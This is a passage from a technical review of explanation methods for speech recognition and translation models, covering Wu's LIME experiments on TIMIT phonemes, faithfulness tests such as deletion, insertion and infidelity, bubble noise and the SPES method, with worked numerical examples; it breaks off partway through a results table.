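The other measure of quality was consistency, the share of frames in Google's explanation that also appear in the explanation for Sphinx or DeepSpeech. Wu expected the explanations to be similar because the recognisers produce similar transcriptions. The thesis used 1,000 clips from Common Voice and 1,000 from TIMIT, an older collection of read sentences. With exact matching, consistency was between 95% and 98% for every method. With Sentence-BERT, it was 82% to 89% for LIME, 69% to 80% for fault localisation and 56% to 63% for the causal method. These figures from the thesis's tables do not match its conclusion that LIME is the least consistent of the three.

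Wu does not compare these figures with chance, and they look much less impressive when that is done. An explanation that covers 93% of a recording will contain about 93% of any frames picked at random. On TIMIT with Sentence-BERT, LIME's explanations for Sphinx covered 76% of the frames, so random picking would give a consistency of about 76%, and the measured value was 84%. Even high consistency would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that ignored the recognisers and selected the loudest frames would give all three the same explanation.

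LIME's explanations for Google's recogniser on TIMIT covered only 44% of the frames, against 76% for each of the other two. Wu infers that Google's recogniser can produce its transcription from less of the recording. That seems right, but silencing frames cannot show whether it extracts more from each sound or is better at guessing the missing words.

### Phonemes with known boundaries

In these experiments nobody knew which frames were the right ones. The group hoped to have an answer to compare with in its second study, *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023), so it moved to phoneme recognition, a simpler task in which the model writes down individual speech sounds instead of words. Wu's thesis describes the experiment in full. The model was a standard one from Kaldi, a toolkit for building recognisers. The recordings came from TIMIT, for which experts had marked by hand where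 each sound begins and ends. All 630 speakers read the same sentence, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year".

Wu avoided words because a word in a transcript also depends on the words around it, so it doesn't map clearly to a stretch of audio. A phoneme should depend mainly on its own sound and its immediate neighbours. As an alternative to expert annotation, Wu also considered the known method of removing the parts an explanation marks as important, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy, but this takes a lot of computing. The shared sentence allowed comparisons between groups of speakers.

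The program silences random segments of the recording and has Kaldi transcribe each mutant. To explain the phoneme in position P, it sets f_P(m) to 1 if mutant m leaves that phoneme unchanged and to 0 if it does not. LIME then fits a weighted sum g_P, of the kind given above, by minimising

L = Σᵢ εᵢ × ( f_P(mᵢ) − g_P(mᵢ) )²

where εᵢ is the cosine similarity between mutant mᵢ and the original recording. The ranking of the segments by their weights is the explanation. Each phoneme gets its own ranking, so this design can deal with a single mistake in the output, which the first study could not.

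Plain LIME silences segments anywhere in the sentence. Wu added two variants:

- LIME-WS (window segment) silences only segments inside a short window, on the grounds that distant sounds hardly affect a phoneme.
- LIME-TS (time segment) also uses a window, but it replaces the experts' segments with equal slices of 70 milliseconds. It therefore works on recordings that nobody has annotated. The experts' segments average 78 milliseconds.

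Wu counted how often the segment that the experts had marked for a phoneme came first in the ranking, or among the first three or five:

| Method | First | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random rankings | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

Wu calls this measure validity and concludes that LIME-TS is the most reliable of the three methods.

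### Agreement with annotators is not faithfulness

The experts marked where the speaker produced each sound, but they could not have known what Kaldi used to recognise it. A forced aligner would get nearly perfect scores on this test without running the model.

A faithful explanation could also fail the test. In Wu's example of a mutant, silence replaces an "s" and the model then writes the neighbouring "d" as "dh", the first sound of "this". The "s" evidently mattered for the "d", so a method that ranked the "s" first might be right about the model, but this would be counted as a miss in the test. Another difficulty is that TIMIT labels the brief closure before the burst of a consonant such as "d" as a separate segment. The closure is already almost silent, so silencing it should change very little, and a perturbation method can hardly rank it first.

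Wu's error analysis shows the same conflict. The model often wrote "uw", the vowel of "too", for the "er" in "your" or "year". For female speakers, the segments that LIME-WS most often ranked highest for this mistake were the closure, the "d" and the vowel of "dark", the word after "your". Wu reads this as a hint about where to improve the model, and it may be a good one, but those segments are wrong by the validity measure.

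Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in a better way, by training text classifiers that could use at most ten words for any decision. They therefore knew which words the classifiers relied on, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They also deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to classify by the snow. An explanation that highlighted the wolf would have matched what any human annotator would mark, but it would have been wrong about what the classifier used.

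The thesis describes the window in one place as lying around the phoneme under study and in another as sliding over the whole recording. If it stays near the phoneme, distant segments can never get a high score, so the method assumes part of the answer. The fair comparison would then be a random choice within the window. With a window of ten segments, for example, a random choice would put the right segment first 10% of the time and in the top three 30% of the time. Wu reports 3% and 9% for random rankings with LIME-WS, about what one would expect from picking among all the segments of the sentence. If the window slides over the whole recording, the objection is much weaker, because the method also tests distant segments.

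LIME-TS also benefits from a looser scoring rule. Its slices don't line up with the experts' boundaries, so a phoneme usually overlaps two slices, and either one counts as a hit. Wu admits that this rule and the smaller segments help LIME-TS "look more attractive". The gain is small for random rankings, from 9% to 12% in the top three, but it is probably larger for a method that often misses by one segment. For example, a slice may contain the end of an "s" and the beginning of a vowel. If silencing that slice changes the vowel, LIME-TS gets the credit even if the "s" made the difference. Measuring how much of the rise from 49% to 86% is due to this would require scoring both variants on the same segments.

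The scores also differ between men and women. Plain LIME ranked the experts' segment first for 42% of the phonemes in men's recordings and 35% in women's. Wu links this to the model recognising male speech better, because 70% of the speakers in its training data are men. If so, the score depends on the model as well as on the explanation. The model may rely more on neighbouring sounds when the speaker is a woman, in which case an accurate explanation would score lower.

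The study shows that LIME can find roughly where a sound occurs far more often than chance. This matters because the influences on this model should be mostly local, so a method that placed the evidence for the "d" of "dark" at the other end of the sentence would almost certainly be wrong. But plain LIME left the marked segment out of its top three for 38% of the phonemes, on a task that Wu had chosen for its simplicity. For the reasons above, some of those explanations may still be faithful to the model, but probably not all.

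Wu accepts that the results may not carry over to recognisers with language models, where a word can depend on distant context. A narrow window could hide the long-range influences that an auditor might be looking for there. When Ranjan and colleagues compared methods on Whisper and Canary-Qwen, plain LIME came last on all five of their measures, including the deletion test.

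## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an evaluator changes the parts of the input that the explanation scores high or low, runs the model again and compares the change in output with the scores. Agreement with annotators, as in the TIMIT experiment, is weak evidence of faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about images.

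Many tests follow this pattern, and their results don't always agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace the disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They show that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

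### Deletion on whole sentences

The deletion test, which removes the highest-scored parts first, comes from image classification, where *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) calls it pixel flipping.

In 2020, Trinh and Mandel tested explanations of speech recognition by adding noise to the features the explanation ranked highest for one word, then checking that this word changed and the others did not. Fucci and colleagues object that requiring the other words to stay the same makes no sense for an autoregressive model, which predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. If noise over "next" makes the model write "text", the following word may change too, even though its own audio is intact and the explanation for "next" was right.

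Their own version scores the whole sentence:

1. Put the maps of all the tokens on a common scale, so that no token dominates, and average them into one map for the sentence.
2. Set the highest-scored 5% of the spectrogram's cells to zero and let the model write the text again. Do this for every recording in the test set.
3. Compute the WER for speech recognition, or BLEU for translation.
4. Repeat with 10%, 15% and so on, until nothing is left.
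5. Plot the results against the share of cells removed and take the area under the curve.

A faithful ranking removes the important cells first, so the text gets worse early. WER then rises early, which makes the area under its curve large, while BLEU falls early, which makes the area small. Fucci and colleagues cap WER at 100 because a model given a badly degraded recording sometimes writes long invented passages, and the extra words would push WER far above that.

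Here is an invented example with a good and a poor ranking, in steps of 20% to keep it short:

| Cells removed | WER, good ranking | WER, poor ranking | BLEU, good ranking | BLEU, poor ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 20% | 70 | 15 | 8 | 31 |
| 40% | 90 | 25 | 2 | 24 |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 0 | 12 |
| 80% | 100 | 75 | 0 | 3 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 83 | 43 | 5.5 | 17.5 |

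Each step contributes its width times the average of the values at its two ends. For the good ranking, the first step contributes 0.2 × (10 + 70) / 2 = 8, and the five steps add up to 8 + 16 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 83.

The curve for every ranking starts and ends at the same two points, so the area depends only on what happens in between. An area means little unless it is compared with that of a random ranking or another method, because removing cells in random order also damages the text. If a random order scored 45 in this example, the poor ranking would be worse than no explanation.

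Ranjan and colleagues delete whole frames instead of cells, and measure what happens to one token while the earlier tokens stay fixed:

drop(k) = log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, X) − log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, X without the top k frames)

They call the summary an area *over* the curve and count lower values as better. But by the formula, a faster drop in confidence gives a larger value, so their numbers make sense only as the area under the curve of the model's remaining confidence. Anyone comparing deletion scores from different papers first has to check whether higher or lower is better in each.

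### How a deletion score can mislead

The best-known objection is that blanked audio may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The output text may then get much worse because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing cells carried little information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats this as one of the worst flaws of pixel flipping. It argues that lost information and the unusual pattern of isolated pixels both lower a classifier's score, and it adds random masking to the comparison to show the second effect.

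For speech, the usual but incomplete reply is that models that use SpecAugment, like those of Fucci and colleagues, have already been trained on blanked spectrograms.

SpecAugment usually hides a few whole strips, each covering a range of frames or frequencies, while the deletion test removes irregular patches and eventually everything. In a related test, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, look only at the first 20% of deletion, because they consider the input too degraded beyond that point for the model to produce meaningful output. In the invented example, the first 20% accounts for only 5.5 of the 40 points of WER area between the good and the poor ranking. The later steps are still somewhat informative, because if the text is preserved after 40% of the cells are deleted, the model could do without those cells. But a large area partly reflects how the model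 behaves on heavily degraded input, as well as under normal listening conditions.

Researchers in other fields have tried gentler ways of removing parts of the input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* fills the gaps in a photograph with a simple inpainting algorithm. In a spectrogram, a fill based on neighbouring cells might restore the vowel that the evaluator wanted to remove. For text models, researchers have masked each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method with higher scores on average can keep more words, and may look better for that reason alone. They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives every method the same average. Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, lowers their average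 from 0.6 to 0.45. Deletion in fixed 5% steps doesn't have this problem, because it removes the same number of cells for every method.

The deletion test also favours methods that work by blanking. SPES sets random patches to zero and records the effect, and the test then does the same to the top-scored cells. A gradient describes the response to tiny changes, so it could be accurate and still score badly on deletion. Fucci and colleagues also chose the settings of SPES by their deletion scores on separate validation recordings, where the settings they tried for blanking the spectrogram scored from 78.55 to 95.37. They tuned the competing methods the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the winner is still the method that best fits this test.

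How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know what the model would write if a sound were missing should test by removing sounds. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluator must justify a test by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. A harder test for SPES would replace the removed sounds with something SPES never used, such as noise. The advantage is not decisive, since in Ranjan and colleagues' deletion test, their attention-based method beat blanking out stretches of time.

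A more serious limitation for an auditor is that sentence-level deletion does not test the map of any single token. If someone swapped the finished maps for "So" and "step", both explanations would be wrong, but the sentence average, and therefore the deletion score, would stay the same. The scores for earlier words also barely affect the result, because the test removes only audio. When Fucci and colleagues blanked earlier words separately from the audio, as SPES does, and varied the blanking probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the deletion score stayed between 94.42 and 94.50.

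Ranjan and colleagues' version tests single tokens, and fixing the earlier tokens keeps one error from causing others. But if "So what was the next" is enough for the model to predict "step", its probability will hardly fall whichever frames the evaluator removes. Every map then looks poor, even one that correctly gives all the audio low scores.

In the sentence-level test, errors in early words cause errors in later ones. Fucci and colleagues no longer require the other words to stay the same, but WER still counts these later errors. If removing the highest-ranked sounds happens to make the model get the first few words wrong, the ranking may therefore get credit for errors in words whose sounds are still there.

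Areas computed at different resolutions can't be compared directly. Papi and colleagues ran the deletion test on SPES maps for an English recogniser and got an area of 91.3. With the same recogniser, they then reduced the same maps to one score per time step, removed whole frames, and got 52.9. Part of the drop comes from lost detail, but the type of deletion also changes. Removing a fifth of the cells can take the strongest frequencies out of every word, while removing a fifth of the frames leaves the rest of the recording untouched. The method of reducing the maps also affects the result. On development data, averaging the scores gave 53.03 and taking the maximum gave 57.04. Attention weights exist only for time steps, so the fair comparison is with the reduced maps.

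### Insertion and infidelity

The insertion test starts with a fully masked recording, restores the highest-scored parts first and measures how quickly the correct text returns. It tests whether the highlighted parts are enough for the model to produce that text, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs them. The early steps of insertion matter most, but the problem of unfamiliar input is also worst there, because the model has to produce text from a few fragments surrounded by blanks.

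The two tests can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. Imagine that the model's probability for "step" depends on the two halves of the vowel and on the final "p":

| Sounds present | Probability of "step" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9 |
| One half of the vowel and the "p" | 0.9 |
| Both halves of the vowel, no "p" | 0.7 |
| One half of the vowel only | 0.7 |
| The "p" only | 0.1 |

One explanation highlights the first half of the vowel, and another highlights the "p". Removing the half vowel changes nothing, because the other half makes up for it, while removing the "p" lowers the score by 0.2, so the "p" does better on the deletion test. But the half vowel alone gives a score of 0.7 and the "p" alone only 0.1, so the half vowel does better on the insertion test. Text researchers call the one-step versions of these tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and they are two of the three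 tests that Shanklin and colleagues show to conflict. Because speech has a lot of this redundancy, an evaluator should report both deletion and insertion results.

The third is infidelity, which checks the size of the scores as well as their order. The evaluator makes many random changes δ to the input and compares the predicted effect of each with the actual one:

infidelity = average over δ of ( Σᵢ δᵢsᵢ − [ f(X) − f(X − δ) ] )²

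Here sᵢ is the score of part i, δᵢ is the amount subtracted from it, and f is the model's output, which Ranjan and colleagues define as the log-probability of the token. If the drop predicted from the scores is 0.7 and the real drop is 0.8, this change contributes 0.01. Lower values are better.

The formula assumes that effects add up, but in the example above they do not. Removing either half of the vowel alone has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 0.8. No pair of scores can predict all three results, so even the best possible map has some infidelity. The result also depends on which random changes the evaluator makes and on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the picture or the ranking. Ranjan and colleagues' maps sum to 1 for each token, whereas a drop in log-probability has no such limit, so part of the infidelity they measure may come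 from a mismatch of scale.

They describe their measures as proxies, not as proof that the highlighted audio caused the output. They also warn that careless masking can break the speech's continuity in time.

### Flipping one word into another

Some explanations are meant to show why a model chose one word over another, such as "curiosa" over "curioso" when translating "I am curious" into Italian. Conti and colleagues test these explanations by hiding more and more of the input, starting with the highest-scored regions, and checking whether the model switches to the other word. An explanation is better if they can hide less of the input to cause the switch.

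A classifier with two labels can only keep its answer or flip it, but a speech-to-text model may also write a synonym or nonsense. Conti and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of cases in which the model still writes one of the two words, and the flip rate, the share of those cases in which it has switched to the other word. If the model still writes "curiosa" or "curioso" in 80 of 200 cases and has switched words in 56 of those 80, coverage is 40% and the flip rate is 70%.

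Coverage and flip rate are of little use separately. If an explanation highlights everything the model needs for the word "curious", hiding the highlighted input will remove the whole word, not just its gender, and coverage will drop sharply. The flip rate is then based on the few cases where the word remains, which may not be typical. High coverage with no flips is just as uninformative, because hiding an irrelevant patch of silence would give the same result.

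The test assumes that the model chose the word because of something in the audio. If the masculine form is the model's default, hiding audio cannot push it towards the feminine, even if the map is accurate. Conti and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why masculine forms flipped less often in one of their models. A low flip rate is therefore ambiguous, but a high one at good coverage is fairly strong evidence that the explanation is faithful. Unlike sentence-level deletion, the test provides evidence about a single word.

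*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* uses the test as a filter, analysing only the examples in which hiding between 1% and 20% of the top-scored cells flips the gender. Between 37% and 47% of examples passed. This is a sensible way to discard explanations that fail, but the conclusions then apply only to the examples that remain. Hiding random patches would also flip some words, especially after several attempts, so the filter is useful only to the extent that hiding top-scored cells flips the gender more often than hiding random ones.

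### Compact maps and well-timed maps

Two other measures often appear in the same tables as these tests, although they do not measure faithfulness. One is size, where smaller is better. Fucci and colleagues calculate the share of features that score above a threshold, raise the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and take the area under the resulting curve. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is approximately the average score, so a size of 30 means an average of about 0.3.

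Calculating a map's size does not involve the model. A map with one bright cell in a random place has a size close to zero. Squaring every score in a map makes its size smaller without changing the order of the cells, so a deletion test would give the same result. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat size as a matter of presentation. A compact map is useful to a reader when it is also faithful. Ranjan and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of the total score that falls on the top frames. They say that their method partly favours this measure by design, because the method gives more weight to focused attention.

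The other measure is overlap with word timings. Ranjan and colleagues compare the top-scored frames with the frames where a forced aligner places the word. They divide the number of frames in both sets by the number in either. If the map marks 30 frames, the aligner marks 40 and they share 20, the overlap is 20 / 50, or 0.4. Like the TIMIT test, this measures how well the map matches where we expect the evidence to be, so a map that accurately shows which frames the model used can still score low.

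### Stability and repeatability

A measurement should also give similar results when repeated. Ranjan and colleagues test stability by adding mild noise to a recording or shifting it slightly in time. If the model still outputs the same token, they compute how similar the attribution maps are before and after the change. This assumes that the model reached the token in the same way both times, which may not be true of a fragile model. After a time shift, a correct map should move with the sound, so the evaluator has to shift it back before comparing. Stability also doesn't show that a method is faithful, since one that always highlighted the middle of the recording would be almost perfectly stable.

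Shen and colleagues tested whether attribution methods give consistent explanations for the same recording when the model is trained again. They call this consistency reliability and distinguish it from validity, which for attribution largely means faithfulness. A method needs both, but they tested only reliability.

Their nine versions of wav2vec 2.0 for each task all started from the same pretrained copy. For speaker and gender identification they used 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice. For spoken commands they used a separate collection in which the model has to identify an action, an object and a location. They compared four methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, and feature ablation, which blanks one part at a time. For each pair of versions i and j, the agreement is

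agreement = (1/N) × Σₙ |topᵢ(n) ∩ topⱼ(n)| / |topᵢ(n)|

where N is the number of recordings and topᵢ(n) is the highest-scored fifth of recording n according to version i. Nine versions make 36 pairs. If a recording has 100 frames and two versions share 12 of their top 20, the agreement is 60%.

Shen and colleagues also varied the type of input they scored. The model's convolutional layers turn a raw waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and the Transformer layers then process these vectors. They scored the waveform, the vectors, and a spectrogram, adding a step to convert the spectrogram back into a waveform. They kept the convolutional layers fixed during training, so all nine versions used identical vectors.

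The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input. Agreement was generally low, except for integrated gradients on the vectors for gender identification, where the median was about 70% but the spread was wide. Summing the scores within 20-millisecond frames helped as little as averaging them over words.

Blanking whole words made the maps for spoken commands more repeatable, but it worked less well for the location than for the action and the object, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location. The type of input also made less difference for the location. For speaker and gender identification, Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable combination of method and input.

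These results carry over only partly to models that write text. A transcribed word usually depends on a short stretch of sound. In this respect it is more like a spoken command than a speaker's gender, so repeatable maps should be possible if the blanked regions are large enough. But blanking whole words cannot show which part of a word mattered, or which frequencies. SPES uses patches much smaller than a word and averages the results of 20,000 random maskings, which should reduce the noise. Shen and colleagues did not test anything similar, and they looked only at time, not frequency.

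An autoregressive model also uses the words it has already written as evidence. Two training runs might produce the same transcript while relying on sound and text to different degrees, and faithful maps would then differ. Even the classifiers were less alike than their accuracy suggests. On recordings that at least one version got wrong, which an auditor would most want explained, their agreement was 0.36 for gender and between 0.52 and 0.68 for the other tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

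Training a large recogniser nine times takes more compute than most researchers have. Running a perturbation method twice on the same model, with different random masks, takes much less and would at least show how much of an attribution map is sampling noise.

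## Which parts of the sound does a model use for each word?

Some of the earliest maps linking single words to areas of the spectrogram came from research on hearing in noise. People understood speech in noise much better than the recognisers of the 2010s did. To find out why, Mandel (2016) had both people and a recogniser choose between eight easily confused sentences by one speaker, with most of the sound masked by noise (*Directly Comparing the Listening Strategies of Humans and Machines*).

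### Bubble noise

A program adds enough noise to make a sentence unintelligible, then turns the noise down inside randomly placed ellipses, which Mandel calls bubbles, so that the speech comes through in a few small areas of the spectrogram. It makes hundreds of versions of the sentence, each with the bubbles in different places. If a listener usually recognises "red" when a certain area is audible and usually misses it when noise covers that area, the area probably matters for "red".

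Trinh and Mandel, in *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, describe the calculation in full and extend it to neural networks. For each cell of the spectrogram they compute the correlation

c = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(n₀n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of mixtures in which the listener got the word right and wrong, m₁ and m₀ are the cell's average audibility in those two groups (from 0 for full noise to 1 for none), and s is the standard deviation of its audibility. Suppose a recogniser gets "red" right in 500 of 1,000 mixtures, a cell has an average audibility of 0.6 in those and 0.4 in the others, and s is 0.4. Then c is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A cell goes on the map if its correlation is positive and chance would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 mixtures, 0.25 passes easily.

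The calculation needs both failures and successes, so Trinh and Mandel adjusted the noise until the recogniser got about half the words right. The maps therefore show which parts of the sound the recogniser uses in heavy noise, and it may rely on other parts when the recording is clean.

The 1% threshold is also lenient for a test repeated on thousands of cells, because about one in a hundred irrelevant cells will pass by chance. One of their maps for "six" marked an area at 5,000 to 8,000 hertz before the first word of the sentence. They call this unreasonable, and it may be due to chance.

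Other odd-looking maps were probably right. Only one of the eight sentences contained "green", so a person who caught that word knew the rest of the sentence without hearing it. The maps for the other words in that sentence highlighted the sound of "green". The important area for a word depends on what else the speaker could have said, and may be in a different part of the recording from the word itself.

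In *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, Trinh and Mandel (2020) tested the maps on 100 sentences from recorded meetings, with 1,000 mixtures of each. They compared them with a baseline that ignores the recogniser and marks the loud cells between the start and end of the word. Their score combines their deletion test for single words with its reverse, in which noise covers everything except the marked area and the recogniser should get the target word but not its neighbours. It also accounts for how much of the speech energy each map leaves or removes. Bubble noise scored 6.5 and the baseline 4.7, so bubble noise did find something beyond loudness. But when each method hid the 89% of the energy that it ranked as least important, the recogniser got only 29% of the target words with the bubble maps and 22% with the baseline.

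The bubbles are up to 350 milliseconds wide, longer than many words, so they cannot show much detail. Their shape is the same everywhere, so they also cannot follow a formant as it rises or falls. For each mixture, the method records only whether the recogniser got each word right, which discards any change in the recogniser's confidence. The recognisers in these studies had separate components for sound and language, and Trinh and Mandel left recognisers trained as a single network to future work.

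### Networks that learn where to put the noise

Making hundreds of mixtures for every sentence is slow. In *Bubble Cooperative Networks for identifying important speech cues*, Trinh, McFee and Mandel instead trained a second network to place the noise. This mask estimator takes the clean recording and sets how much noise to add to each cell. They trained it to add as much noise as possible while the recogniser still gives the right answer, so the cells it leaves clean should be the ones the recogniser needs.

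Their very simple recogniser compared two recordings of syllables such as "ada" and decided whether they contained the same one. Its accuracy was 84.0% on clean recordings and 83.8% when the estimator had hidden 97.7% of the spectrogram, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimator often left the quiet ends of the recordings uncovered. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the absence of sound at certain frequencies helps to distinguish vowels, but that the pattern could also be an artefact of the estimator, which reads the recording in only one direction. The same doubt applies to any trained explainer, because its map reflects its own biases as well as the recogniser's.

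Salami Kavaki and Mandel, in *Identifying Important Time-frequency Locations in Continuous Speech Utterances*, moved to a neural recogniser that writes whole utterances, here phone numbers, dates of birth and spelled-out addresses. They trained the recogniser first, froze it, and then trained the estimator to minimise

L = λₐ × (recognition loss) − λₘ × (average of the mask) + λₑ × (average entropy of the mask)

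The mask has a value between 0 (no noise) and 1 (full noise) for each cell. The second term pushes the values up, and the third pushes each of them towards 0 or 1. The weights λ set the balance between the terms.

The estimator put noise on 90.5% of the spectrogram, counting cells with a mask value above 0.5. The character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters, rose from 11.1% to 13.9%. This is about a quarter more errors, though Salami Kavaki and Mandel describe recognition as nearly unchanged. They chose the weights to balance accuracy against the amount of noise, so other weights would have produced a larger or smaller map for the same recogniser. They were surprised that the estimator marked nothing above about 1,700 hertz as important, even for sounds like "s", whose energy is mostly higher.

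The main drawback for an auditor is that the estimator produces one mask for the whole utterance. If the recogniser writes "step", the mask shows which sounds the recogniser needed for the sentence, but not which it needed for "step". Fucci and colleagues add that neither bubble noise nor the mask estimators account for the words a model has already written.

### How SPES scores the spectrogram

Fucci and colleagues designed SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation), first published in November 2024, to fill these gaps. It produces two maps for every token, one of the spectrogram and one of the earlier tokens.

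SPES first divides the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy. It uses SLIC, an image-processing algorithm that spreads a chosen number of centres over the spectrogram, assigns each cell to a centre close to it in position and energy, recomputes the centres and repeats. A patch can therefore follow the outline of a formant. SPES does this three times, with about 400, 500 and 600 patches per second, so two neighbouring cells may share a patch at one scale but not at another. The two-second utterance "So what was the next step?" has 16,000 cells, which SPES divides into 800, 1,000 and 1,200 patches, averaging about 20, 16 and 13 cells each.

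The number of patches k grows with the length of the recording only up to a limit:

k = min(length in seconds, τ) × patches per second

The limit τ is 7.5 seconds for recognition and 5 seconds for translation. Without it, a long recording would have too many patches for 20,000 maskings to separate their effects. When Fucci and colleagues did not limit the number of patches, the deletion score fell steadily with duration, and on recordings longer than 30 seconds a fixed number scored 7.49 points better. The limit solves this but makes the explanations of long recordings less detailed. A 30-second recording gets the same 3,000 patches at the coarsest scale as a 7.5-second one, so each patch is four times as large.

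SPES then makes 20,000 copies of the spectrogram. In each copy, every patch has a 50% chance of being set to zero. The model processes each copy with the earlier tokens kept the same as in its original output. Fucci and colleagues also tried hiding 30% and 70% of the patches. They suspect that hiding 30% disrupts the model too little and hiding 70% removes too much information.

The effect of each masking is the change in the model's prediction for the token. SPES measures it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original probabilities P and the new probabilities Q,

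r = Σᵥ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where v runs over the model's whole vocabulary, 8,000 tokens for English and 16,000 each for German and Spanish. If nothing changes, r is zero. Fucci and colleagues prefer this to the probability of the chosen token alone because a model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. Many systems also keep several candidate sentences open while they write, so a token that is not the most probable at one step can still end up in the text.

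The score of a cell is the average of r over the maskings that hid it:

score of a cell = (sum of r over the maskings that hid the cell) / (number of those maskings)

The divergence r measures how much the prediction changes, but not whether the word became more or less likely. Suppose the model gives "step" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.4. Hiding a misleading noise raises "step" to 0.9, and r is 0.31. Hiding part of the word lowers "step" to 0.25, and r is 0.27. Both areas look important on the map, although the noise made "step" less likely and the part of the word made it more likely. A bright area in a SPES map therefore affected the prediction but did not necessarily support the word. Conti and colleagues changed this part of SPES to explain why a model chose one word over another.

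### Three patches and a few maskings

An invented example shows why SPES needs so many maskings. The spectrogram has three patches, A (the "st" of "step"), B (its vowel) and C (a hum that has no effect on the model). Before any masking, the model gives "step" a probability of 0.90, "stop" 0.08 and everything else in the vocabulary a combined 0.02.

| Hidden patches | "step" | "stop" | Other | r |
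|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

After these four maskings, A scores 0.25, B scores 0.80, and C scores (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40. The useless hum (C) scores higher than the "st" (A) because one of the maskings that hid the hum also hid the vowel.

Including the remaining combinations corrects the order. Hiding A and C has the same effect as hiding A alone, with r = 0.25. Hiding A and B, with or without C, leaves "step" with 0.05 and "stop" with 0.10, so r is 2.51. Averaged over all the combinations, A scores 1.38, B 1.66 and C 0.89. C, the hum, still has a high raw score because other patches were often hidden at the same time. This raises every patch's score by a similar amount, so only the differences between scores matter. A real recording has too many combinations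 to try them all, so many random maskings are used instead, which make these increases only approximately equal.

### The earlier words, and a problem of scale

To make the map of the earlier tokens, SPES leaves the audio intact and hides some of the tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, and SPES sets each vector to zero with a probability of 40%. It does this 2,000 times and computes the divergences and averages as before.

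Fucci and colleagues also tried hiding sounds and words together. At the same 40%, the deletion score on their validation recordings fell from 94.50 to 74.36. Removing "next" from the text changes the prediction for "step" whichever sounds are hidden, so part of that change is wrongly attributed to the audio patches hidden along with it, which blurs the audio map.

Masking the sound and the earlier words separately can fail when either is enough to predict the next word. Suppose the model could write "step" either from the sound or from the words "what was the next". Hiding one leaves the other, so the prediction hardly changes in either case, and neither map shows that the model had two sufficient sources of evidence.

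Finally, SPES subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This puts the maps of all tokens on a common scale, which the sentence-level deletion test requires, and it raised the deletion score by an average of 2.57 points on the validation recordings. SPES then rescales the two maps of each token together, so that the lowest score across both becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Fucci and colleagues intend this to show the relative importance of sound and text for the token.

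The final scores can't reliably show whether the model relied more on the sound or on earlier tokens, because the first rescaling has already removed that information. In the example, the patches have raw scores of 1.38, 1.66 and 0.89, which become 0.22, 1.10 and −1.32. Suppose three earlier tokens have raw scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, which become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. After the stretch, the third token scores 1.00 and the vowel scores 0.89, although hiding the vowel affected the prediction far more (a raw score of 1.66 against 0.06). If the effects of the three tokens had been ten times as large, their final scores would have been the same.

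None of this changes the rankings within each map, and the deletion test depends only on those rankings. But the brightness of a sound isn't comparable with that of a word, and the brightest cell may not have had a large effect.

### What the tests found

Fucci and colleagues evaluated SPES on MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with transcripts and translations, using one model to recognize English speech and two to translate it into German and Spanish. They chose these languages because German word order differs more from English than Spanish does.

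In the recognition maps for the example utterance, the bright areas move forward through the recording from "So" to "step". In the German translation, "war", "nächste" and "Schritt" depend on much the same areas as "was", "next" and "step". The translation puts "Was" ("what") before "also" ("so"), and the maps correctly show this reversal of the English order. The question mark has no clear area in either language.

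Fucci and colleagues compared SPES with two other methods. One hides single cells at random instead of patches, also with 20,000 maskings. The other is bubble noise, which they improved by adding the divergence and a map of the earlier tokens. Bubble noise is slow, so they used only 1,000 maskings, which took about as long as 20,000 with SPES. Good maps have high deletion scores for recognition, low deletion scores for translation, and small sizes for both.

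| | SPES | Single cells | Bubble noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, deletion | 92.54 | 71.39 | 65.02 |
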